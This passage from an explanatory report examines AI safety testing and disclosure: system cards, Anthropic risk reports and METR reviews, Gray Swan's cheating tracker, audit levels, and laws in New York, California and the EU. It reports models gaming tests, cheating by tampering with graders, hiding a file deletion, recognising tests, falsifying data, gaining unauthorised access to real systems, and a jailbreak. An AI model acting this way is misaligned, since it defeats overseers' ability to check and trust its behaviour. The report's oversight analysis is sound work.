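OpenAI was more explicit in the GPT-5.5 card the following month. It said at the start that it generally uses GPT-5.5's results for GPT-5.5 Pro and tests Pro separately where the extra computation could materially affect the risk. This answers Brundage's complaint about disclosure, though OpenAI still decides which tests to repeat.

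A card can also include results that its developer considers largely irrelevant. In the card for *GPT-5.2-Codex*, a programming model, OpenAI published scores for chat conversations "for consistency with our general practice" but explained that it didn't think they reflected the model's real-world risk. An automated report that showed only the scores would have misled readers.

### What the tests cost

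The price of testing AI varies widely with the kind of test. Companies charge for AI models by the token, a chunk of text often shorter than a word. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, a test of 1,000 short conversations would cost $30 if each used 3,000 tokens, including the autograder's. Running it every week would cost a developer about $1,560 a year.

Tests of AI agents cost far more, because an agent may work through hundreds of steps and each attempt can go differently. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4 Thinking 16 attempts at each of 15 simulated cyberattacks, 240 in all, and counted each one as passed if at least one attempt succeeded. The card doesn't give the number of tokens, but at the same assumed price, the cost could rise quickly.

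| Tokens per attempt | Cost per attempt | Cost of 240 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $100 | $24,000 |
| 100 million | $1,000 | $240,000 |

These token budgets are realistic. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a test of hacking ability by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. A developer that saves money by using fewer tokens can therefore make its model look less dangerous. OpenAI recommends that evaluators publish the budget and describe such scores as lower bounds.

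OpenAI cites the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, where changing the software that connects a model to its tools changed both the score and the cost on the same benchmark. Even a test without a long agent task can be expensive if the model itself is expensive, as Mahajan's $6,000 mistake showed.

Agent tests also need people to read the results. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they would take a human. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that the model had succeeded on some tasks by exploiting shortcuts instead of doing the intended work, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours. A fully automated report would have included the 13-hour estimate.

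Expert red-teaming, in which skilled people attack a system to find its weaknesses, is even harder to run weekly. The UK institute's experts found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked across the malicious hacking requests OpenAI gave them. They also built software to reuse it throughout long tasks. Automated tests can now repeat this attack with little effort, and OpenAI's attacker programs may make new ones easier to find.

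Writing a good test can also take expert time. For one biology test, OpenAI had scientists with doctorates write out 52 laboratory procedures they had used themselves, with three questions on each. Another 12 experts then answered the 156 questions so that OpenAI could compare the model with people. Running the test again costs little, but if the questions leak or models can answer nearly all of them correctly, OpenAI will have to pay experts to write new ones.

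A developer that published weekly results would therefore probably rerun the cheap tests and reuse the results of the expensive ones from the last major release. That would be sensible if the report gave the date, model version and token budget for each result. Without those details, a six-month-old result for hacking ability could appear beside last night's harassment score as if they were equally recent.

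## Anthropic's risk reports and METR's review: whether an outsider can rely on them

Judging how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe takes more than a score on a harassment or jailbreak test. It requires an argument based on what the model can do, how it has behaved and which safeguards surround it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes such arguments in its risk reports and concludes each one with a level of risk such as "low". METR, which cut its estimate for GPT-5.4 after people had read the results, has reviewed several of these reports, sometimes with access to evidence that Anthropic withheld from the public.

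### Two reports a year

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was a trial run that assessed the Claude models the company had deployed by summer 2025. It rated the risk that misaligned models, which pursue goals their developer did not intend, would contribute to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". A report on one model, Claude Opus 4.6, followed on 11 February 2026. Anthropic published a broader risk report later that month and the next in August.

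The August report covers models that existed on 15 July. By December, customers could use Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, both released after that date, so the report described older models. ETSI's complaint that audits go out of date applies here too, but software alone could not write a new argument every week.

In August Anthropic also raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", although it thought the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". If the same evidence can support either rating, a reader would learn little from a web page that showed only the rating.

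### The argument about misalignment

The misalignment argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) consists of eight claims.

| Subject | Anthropic's claim |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities |
| Known misalignment | The expected harm is low |
| Unknown, severe misalignment in most situations | It is very unlikely to exist |
| Unknown, severe misalignment in particular situations | The expected harm is low |
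| Safeguards against known or situation-specific misalignment | They are likely to prevent a catastrophe |
| Safeguards against unknown misalignment in most situations | They are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe |
| Completeness | Anthropic has considered the threats well enough |
| Misalignment that somebody engineers on purpose | The risk is low |

This is more useful than a table of scores because a sceptic can look for the weakest claim. The third claim is among the most important, and Anthropic gives four reasons for it: experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to cause trouble, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. Anthropic thinks each reason makes hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that together they make it "very unlikely".

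The tests support that conclusion only if a misaligned model would fail them. Suppose the other three reasons leave a 5% chance that a model is misaligned, the tests catch 80% of misaligned models, and they never raise a false alarm. (These numbers are invented.) After a clean result, the chance is

(5% × 20%) ÷ (5% × 20% + 95%) ≈ 1%

If misaligned models can often recognise the tests and behave well in them, the tests might catch only 20% of those models. The chance that a model with a clean result is misaligned is then about 4%. Anthropic would publish the same clean result in both cases.

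Anthropic lists this problem among the argument's limitations, saying that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. It also warns that capabilities could change suddenly as models grow. The report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which is a form of self-assessment.

Some of the disclosures reflect badly on Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses a production training run that trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour, and agents that had unmonitored access to sensitive resources. Admissions like these make the report more credible, but the public could not tell what Anthropic had left out.

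### What METR concluded in October

METR could assess Anthropic's argument, at least in part. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers say that Anthropic's feedback led to minor changes but did not alter their conclusions. The veto is still a weakness, because readers never learn about a review that a company blocks.

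The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and to its alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as intended. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

These conclusions are compatible. A model that cannot carry out a long, complicated act of sabotage is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, even if it is misaligned. To rely on alignment instead, Anthropic would have to show that the model wouldn't attempt sabotage even if it could, which is much harder.

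A low risk rating might last as models improve if it is based on good safeguards, but not if it is based on the models' limited capabilities. METR (2026) wrote in its June progress report that AI agents could already recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, work that would take people weeks. A developer that automatically renewed a "low" rating because nothing had gone wrong could fail to notice when the main reason for the rating no longer held.

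Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. If the methods would miss it, a considerably more dangerous model might have received the same rating, so the rating by itself is weak evidence. METR's agreement adds some evidence because it rests partly on a separate judgement about what the models could do.

The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. After reading them, the reviewers thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A company can have good reasons to withhold such examples, since details of what a monitor misses could help people get past it. But here the omission made the company look safer, and an outsider without access to the internal report could not have noticed.

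### Earlier objections and Anthropic's response

METR (2026) had already raised evaluation awareness in March, as its main disagreement with the Opus 4.6 report. METR (2026) says Anthropic shared the text of five redacted passages, an internal review and answers to METR's questions for that review. In May, METR (2026) found that the February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research and development, the risk that AI speeds up AI development. Anthropic prepared changes to both reports, so the reviews had some practical effect.

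Anthropic does not appear to have published a reply to the October review, but it had already changed the terms for later reviews. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff would have almost the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. It also gave them company hardware and a place to work. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*).

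On 5 November, METR published two documents based on deeper access. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

METR saw more confidential evidence for the other document, its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but the public cannot see most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic redacted it, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

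That is much better than leaving things out silently. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Other experts might have reached a different conclusion from the same evidence, which the public cannot check.

Deeper access can also expose mistakes a company has missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, it noticed a set the search had missed and found the fourth case there. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

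The fourth incident happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic's February report on that model and METR's March review both appeared months before anyone noticed the incident. Anthropic had evidence of it but didn't know, so METR couldn't take that evidence into account.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. In a 2025 experiment, Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models which came from tests. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning that if given one test and one real conversation, it would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92.

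That experiment showed whether models could recognise a test when asked. More recent measurements track whether models say unprompted, in their written reasoning, that they might be in a test. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card includes two sets of such results.

| Test | Model | Runs with signs of awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated coding work inside OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| Simulated coding work inside OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
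| Apollo Research's scenarios, very high reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Apollo Research's scenarios, very high reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo Research's scenarios, maximum reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |

For the coding test, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to earlier models. In the original conversations, the rate was only 0.76%. The simulation was fairly realistic, however. When another model was given the simulated and original versions together and asked to pick the real one, it chose Astra's simulated version 42.6% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%.

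Astra seriously misbehaved 53% less often than GPT-5.6 Sol in this simulation. OpenAI checked whether evaluation awareness explained the improvement by excluding every task in which either model's reasoning showed signs of it. Astra's rate was then about 57% lower. This is good evidence that the awareness visible in the models' reasoning did not cause the improvement, but a model can also recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

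The second set of results comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. It had three days to test Astra in six scenarios. In one, the model did simulated research and had opportunities to falsify data. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100.

An automated report would show a huge improvement. But Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, because Astra so often showed signs of recognising the tests and the testing period was short.

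Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access appeared to be available by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they forbade its use more explicitly. Its reasoning often included the possibility that the environment was simulated. If Astra attacks only when it correctly judges that the targets are simulated, these results are much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use.

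But models can also be wrong about whether they are in a test. In the four incidents Anthropic described, testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. A model that behaves recklessly only in tests is still dangerous if it can mistake real systems for a test.

### The comparison with Volkswagen

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a well-known example of a product that performed better in its official test than in normal use. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the cars' software could detect an emissions test from signs such as the steering wheel's position, and then turned the emissions controls fully on. In normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the official test every week would have produced a clean result every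 time. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads.

The comparison holds for anyone deciding how much to trust a passing result. If a product behaves differently when it detects a test, for whatever reason, the result does not show how it will behave in use.

The comparison with Volkswagen fails on blame, because people designed Volkswagen's software to cheat, whereas an AI model could behave differently in tests without any engineer intending it. Training might reward good behaviour mainly in situations that resemble tests, and the model might learn to be careful only in those situations. The developer could then publish a misleading result in good faith, and a law against lying would do little to prevent it.

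A model can recognise a test without cheating on it. Volkswagen's cars were shown to emit more on the road, but the high rates of test awareness in Astra's reasoning don't prove that it would behave worse outside the tests. This is also harder to check in a model than in a car, because no instrument measures misalignment as directly as one can measure nitrogen oxides in a moving car's exhaust. The closest equivalents to a road test are replaying real conversations and monitoring a model in use, and both depend on a grader noticing the misbehaviour.

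### Gray Swan's tracker

An outsider can publish frequent results without seeing a company's secrets. On 1 December 2026, the AI security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public website with results for 78 models. Its researchers write the tests and run them on each new release. The site's reports dated between 10 and 18 November cover five models.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test of how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the task or crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one example, an agent was supposed to free up storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

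The results for eight of the 20 models show how much the models differ. The Claude and Grok 4.7 results come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
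| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Unlike a saturated test, this test clearly distinguishes between models. It also lets customers compare companies, which no developer's own report allows.

Small differences mean much less, because the overall cheating rate is the average of 25 scenarios and each one can contribute up to four percentage points. The 3.3-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Claude models could therefore come from a single scenario. Gemini 3.8 Flash, by contrast, must have cheated in at least 16 scenarios to score 62.8%.

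The test also covers only one kind of misbehaviour. According to InternetUA, Anthropic research in August found that models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously, so a high rate is a good reason to worry. A low rate is weaker evidence of safety, because a model that recognises Gray Swan's scenarios as tests may behave better in them. The UK government's AISI also reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it has found cheating in all its tests of what models can do.

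Gray Swan sensibly keeps its questions private so that developers can't train models on them. But this means outsiders can't check whether a scenario is fair or whether the grader has made mistakes like those OpenAI found in its own tests, so readers have to trust Gray Swan instead of the developer.

Gray Swan's commercial interests make that trust harder to give. It sells AI security, so it benefits when customers worry about unsafe models and see it as an authority on them. It has also worked with OpenAI, whose model came first in the cheating test. The tracker's change log for 2 December mentions a result for an Nvidia model labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", a name Gray Swan uses for its own AI products. It also mentions a credit to Meta on the cheating test. Readers need to know exactly who did what when a company ranks its own products beside other people's, or when a developer helps test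 its rivals. The site does have an independence policy and a way to report errors.

Some evidence suggests that Gray Swan doesn't simply flatter OpenAI. OpenAI's prompt injection result for GPT-6 Astra implies that at least one of 15 independent attacks would succeed about 3% of the time. According to OpenAI, Gray Swan tested the model with 1,810 attacks selected from its public competitions and estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time. That is a large improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol's 27.0%, but almost three times OpenAI's figure for Astra. Neither result is wrong, because the two tests used different attacks, but a reader who saw only OpenAI's would have been too optimistic about how Astra would do against Gray Swan's attackers.

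### AI Assurance Levels and continuous outside auditing

METR and Gray Swan examine very different evidence, and readers need a simple way to tell how much an outside check can establish. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose in January 2026.

| Level | What the auditors can establish | When it is feasible |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, with heavy reliance on information from the company | Now; equals the best current practice |
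| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more access to confidential information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | More of the company's systems and processes, taking still fewer assumptions on trust | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived them in any way that matters | Not yet |

Under Common Criteria, a higher level meant closer scrutiny, but the claims under scrutiny could still be very narrow. An AAL should also reflect how much of the company the auditors examined, which makes it harder to earn a high level with a narrow claim. METR's October review relied on one internal document and would belong near the bottom of this scale. METR's six staff at Anthropic may bring later reviews closer to AAL-2. Even AAL-2 would not rule out serious deception by the company, and a badge labeled only "independently audited"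 would not show that limit.

Some of the proposal's many co-authors work at METR and Apollo Research, which have a stake in it because they could carry out such audits. But the proposal includes strict rules on independence. Auditors would have to disclose financial ties to the companies they audit, and staff would have to wait before moving between jobs at a developer and an auditor. Standard terms would stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, as vendors allegedly did under Common Criteria. A separate non-profit body, whose standards the government would approve, could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

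Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR falls well short of this kind of independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove those supervisors.

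The last point is the strongest. METR has published phrases like "far from adequate", which is evidence that its social ties haven't kept it from publishing criticism. The terms announced in October, a month after Gyges wrote, also removed the veto over risk analysis. But those terms don't give METR the power to make Anthropic change a model or delay its release, and a company that can end an evaluator's access has some influence over what the evaluator says.

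Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries instead that talk of "auditing" is premature. An auditor checks claims against a standard, but companies rarely make standardised claims about loss of control over AI that anyone could clearly prove or disprove, and researchers have no settled way to measure that risk. Anthropic's eight claims are an improvement, though it is hard to imagine what finding would refute "somewhat likely". Until methods improve, an auditor's opinion will depend heavily on personal judgement, and outsiders can assess that judgement only if they can see the evidence, which the November redactions show will be difficult.

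METR has shown that regular assessment across several companies is possible. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that looked at AI agents inside the companies over four weeks. This kind of assessment covers models before their release, which Gray Swan's tracker can't do.

To make such assessments continuously, auditors would need ongoing access that the company could not withdraw over a finding it disliked. They would have to learn promptly of new models and incidents, choose their own tests, and be free to say when the company's safety argument no longer applied. They would also need far more help from software. When Anthropic widened its search for incidents, an initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review. A person spending one minute on each would need about 77 years of full-time work.

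Anthropic gave that job to Claude. An outside auditor would have to use AI as well, but should not rely only on the audited company's models, which might overlook the same kinds of misbehaviour in one another. The auditor could test its AI by planting known incidents among the transcripts and publishing the share the AI finds.

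## New York City's hiring-tool audits and California's AI transparency law: publication required by law

Anthropic chose to publish its risk reports and can end METR's access. Some laws make publication compulsory. New York City has made employers publish audits of their automated hiring tools since July 2023, and California has made the largest AI developers publish safety documents since January 2026. But New York City lets each employer judge whether the law covers its tool, and California lets each developer write the safety rules it must follow.

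### The ratio that employers must publish

New York's Local Law 144 applies to software that scores, ranks or sorts candidates for a job or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may use such a tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received certain notices. The employer hires the auditor, who must be independent.

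The auditor works out what share of each sex and each racial or ethnic group the tool advances, and divides it by the share for the most successful group. The result is called the impact ratio. Suppose a tool advances 60 of 200 men (30%) and 21 of 100 women (21%):

impact ratio for women = 21% ÷ 30% = 0.7

US federal agencies have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.2 and keep using the tool. But the city chose the metric, so an employer can't pick a more flattering one, as ACME could.

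The ratio covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age, disability or pregnancy, and the auditor may omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median, even if the employer's cut-off is much higher. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but the employer interviews only the top 20 candidates, of whom 15 are men and 5 are women. The published ratio would be 1.0, while a ratio based on interviews would be 0.33.

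Many applicants also don't state their sex or race. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected the 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months and found that 83% lacked this information for some applicants. They calculated how far the missing people could change each ratio. For example, if a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.8. If it also rejected 50 people who didn't state their sex, and all of them were women, the true ratio would be

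(40 ÷ 150) ÷ (50 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.53

In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8, though the researchers say the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

Some audits didn't measure the tool's effect on real applicants. The law allows "test data" when an employer has too few real applicants, and 16% of the audit reports used it. In at least one case, a random number function generated the scores of the imaginary applicants. Random scores favour no group on average, so almost any tool would get a good ratio this way. Another audit based only on test data came with a traffic-light dashboard on which every result was green.

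### Employers that publish nothing

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, as a job seeker might, for up to half an hour per employer. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool. Of the 267 employers that had openings in New York at the time, only 14 had posted an audit.

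Wright and colleagues explain why nobody can know whether about 95% of employers were breaking the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. The employer judges whether its own internal process meets any of these conditions. Two companies could use the same software on the same applicants, and only one would need an audit. The law firm Fisher Phillips points out that employers can properly say the law doesn't cover them as long as human managers play the main part in the decision.

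An employer with no audit on its website may therefore have no such tool, a tool outside the law's scope, or an audit that it decided to hide. Wright and colleagues list seven possible explanations and call the situation "null compliance". They wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them.

An employer with a bad result has a good reason to hide it. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, while a rejected applicant could use a published ratio below 0.8 as evidence in a discrimination lawsuit. Nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. But auditors told researchers in a companion study that many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, had ratios below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had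 taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search.

The later and larger collection suggests that this selection is far from complete. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits, so many employers do publish unflattering numbers. But an audit can contain dozens of ratios, and the employers with the worst results may still have published nothing.

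The law did change what at least one company does. The company told the researchers that it has stopped using these tools for jobs in New York but still uses them elsewhere. It is unclear whether that reduced discrimination, since nobody publishes ratios for human recruiters.

### What the city did with the reports

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the law's first two years and called the city's enforcement "ineffective". DCWP had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These potential violations involved issues such as the auditor's independence, the data and method, and where the employer had posted the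 results.

DCWP used neither its workbook for these reviews nor the advice available from the city's technology office. It also relied mainly on complaints, but applicants can hardly complain about a tool if they don't know that an employer used one. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline to complain about a hiring tool, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. The hotline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer.

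DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do more than respond to complaints. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full but declined to start looking for violations on its own initiative, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (They work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and gains from stricter enforcement.) The lack of resources is a fair excuse, but the lack of evidence isn't, because DCWP had examined only companies that had published an audit, which are the least likely to be ignoring the law.

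Enforcement may now get stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that DCWP has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, formerly of the Federal Trade Commission, along with more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. The commissioner can issue subpoenas, and algorithmic decision-making is among the agency's priorities. DCWP could require employers that haven't disclosed their tools to say which ones they use, which outside researchers cannot do.

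### What California's SB 53 requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, addresses catastrophic risks from AI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). Its strictest requirements apply to companies that develop the most advanced models and have annual revenue of at least $500 million.

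These companies must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, they must also implement and comply with the framework, so a company can break the law by violating its own framework. Before releasing a new or substantially modified model, a developer must publish a report on it. For the large companies, the report must include the results of their risk assessments and describe what part outside evaluators played, "if any". A system card containing this information is enough, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The main change for companies that already published system cards was therefore that the reports became compulsory.

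Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models inside the company. These summaries cover a period that the public reports miss, since a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it. But the public can't see them, because the law exempts them from public records requests, according to Plural Policy's digest of the bill.

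SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about a company's compliance with its framework, unless the company made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The ban covers some false statements that the False Claims Act doesn't, because that act protects only the government's money. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is only 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company at the revenue threshold.

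*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, defends this approach. It argues that because AI changes so fast, detailed rules could entrench the wrong policies, while waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 instead leaves companies to design their own precautions, requires them to disclose the evidence and lets public bodies verify it. One of the report's writers now works at the emergency services office and another at Anthropic. New York State and Illinois have passed similar laws. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) is less favourable. It calls the law "foundational but limited" and asks whether a regime centred on disclosure can deal with catastrophic risk.

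California has not yet worked out much of the verification. Singer and colleagues list basic questions it still has to settle, such as how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort incident reports.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The level of detail mattered within weeks, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says the model was the first that the company treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity, although OpenAI had no definitive evidence that it reached that level.

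The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the release broke SB 53. OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. According to Fortune (2026), the group said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards are necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" an ability to work autonomously over long periods. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI did release the model with protections. Its list at the time, quoted in Fortune (2026), included safety training, automated monitoring and restricted access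 to the most advanced capabilities.

OpenAI may well have meant the narrower rule all along. But it wrote the rule, decided what the rule meant and published that decision alongside the model it applied to. Outsiders couldn't hold OpenAI to the stricter reading, and ambiguous wording makes it much easier to argue that a company acted in good faith. As of early December 2026, there appears to have been no public enforcement action over the release.

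ETSI's method would have helped here, because it requires a developer to write its requirements in a form that software can apply. The company would have had to choose between "high cybersecurity risk" and "high cybersecurity risk and long-range autonomy" before running any tests. The rule it chose might still have been a bad one, but everybody would have known whether the company had followed it.

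In July 2026 OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. SB 53 didn't cover the incident, and Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law focuses on events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and a break-in at one company can fall far short of those thresholds.

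The following month OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, asked California to strengthen it. An expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules might also help OpenAI by hindering its competitors. This possible benefit is a reason to read OpenAI's proposals carefully, but it doesn't justify leaving the gap open.

### Reports to a regulator in the European Union

In the EU, the most detailed documents go to officials instead of the public. The AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of the most capable models can show they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, or by other means.

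A company that follows the code gives the European Commission's AI Office a model report by the time it puts a model on the market. The report describes the model, its risks, the tests and safeguards, and why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. The company must update the report when it has grounds to think that reasoning no longer holds, and generally at least every six months for its most capable models. The public gets a summary at most. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules by demanding documents, testing models itself, ordering companies to restrict or withdraw them, and imposing fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

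The EU's AI Act treats AI systems for sensitive uses, including hiring, as high-risk. Most developers of such systems will assess their own compliance. They will check the system against the Act's requirements, sign a declaration of conformity and keep the technical documents in case an authority asks for them. Outside bodies are involved mainly for some biometric systems and for products such as medical devices that already need outside approval. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for hiring tools and similar systems, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

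New York requires an independent auditor for hiring tools but lets employers decide whether the requirement applies to them. The EU will let developers assess their own hiring tools, but a tool that profiles individual applicants will always count as high-risk, however much weight an employer gives its scores.

| Arrangement | Who sees the report | How often | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
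| New York bias audits | Public | Every year | Nothing under this law |
| SB 53 release reports | Public | At each new or substantially modified model | Whatever the company's framework says |
| SB 53 internal-use summaries | State officials | Usually every three months | No fixed response |
| EU model reports | AI Office; sometimes a public summary | At release, then generally every six months | AI Office can demand changes or withdrawal |
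| EU high-risk self-assessment | Authorities, on request | Before sale and after a substantial change | Developer must correct the system; authorities can order its withdrawal |

### What a regulator could do with weekly results

None of these arrangements produces weekly results. How much weekly results would help depends on their format, the regulator's staff and powers, and whether anyone had decided beforehand what should happen after a failure.

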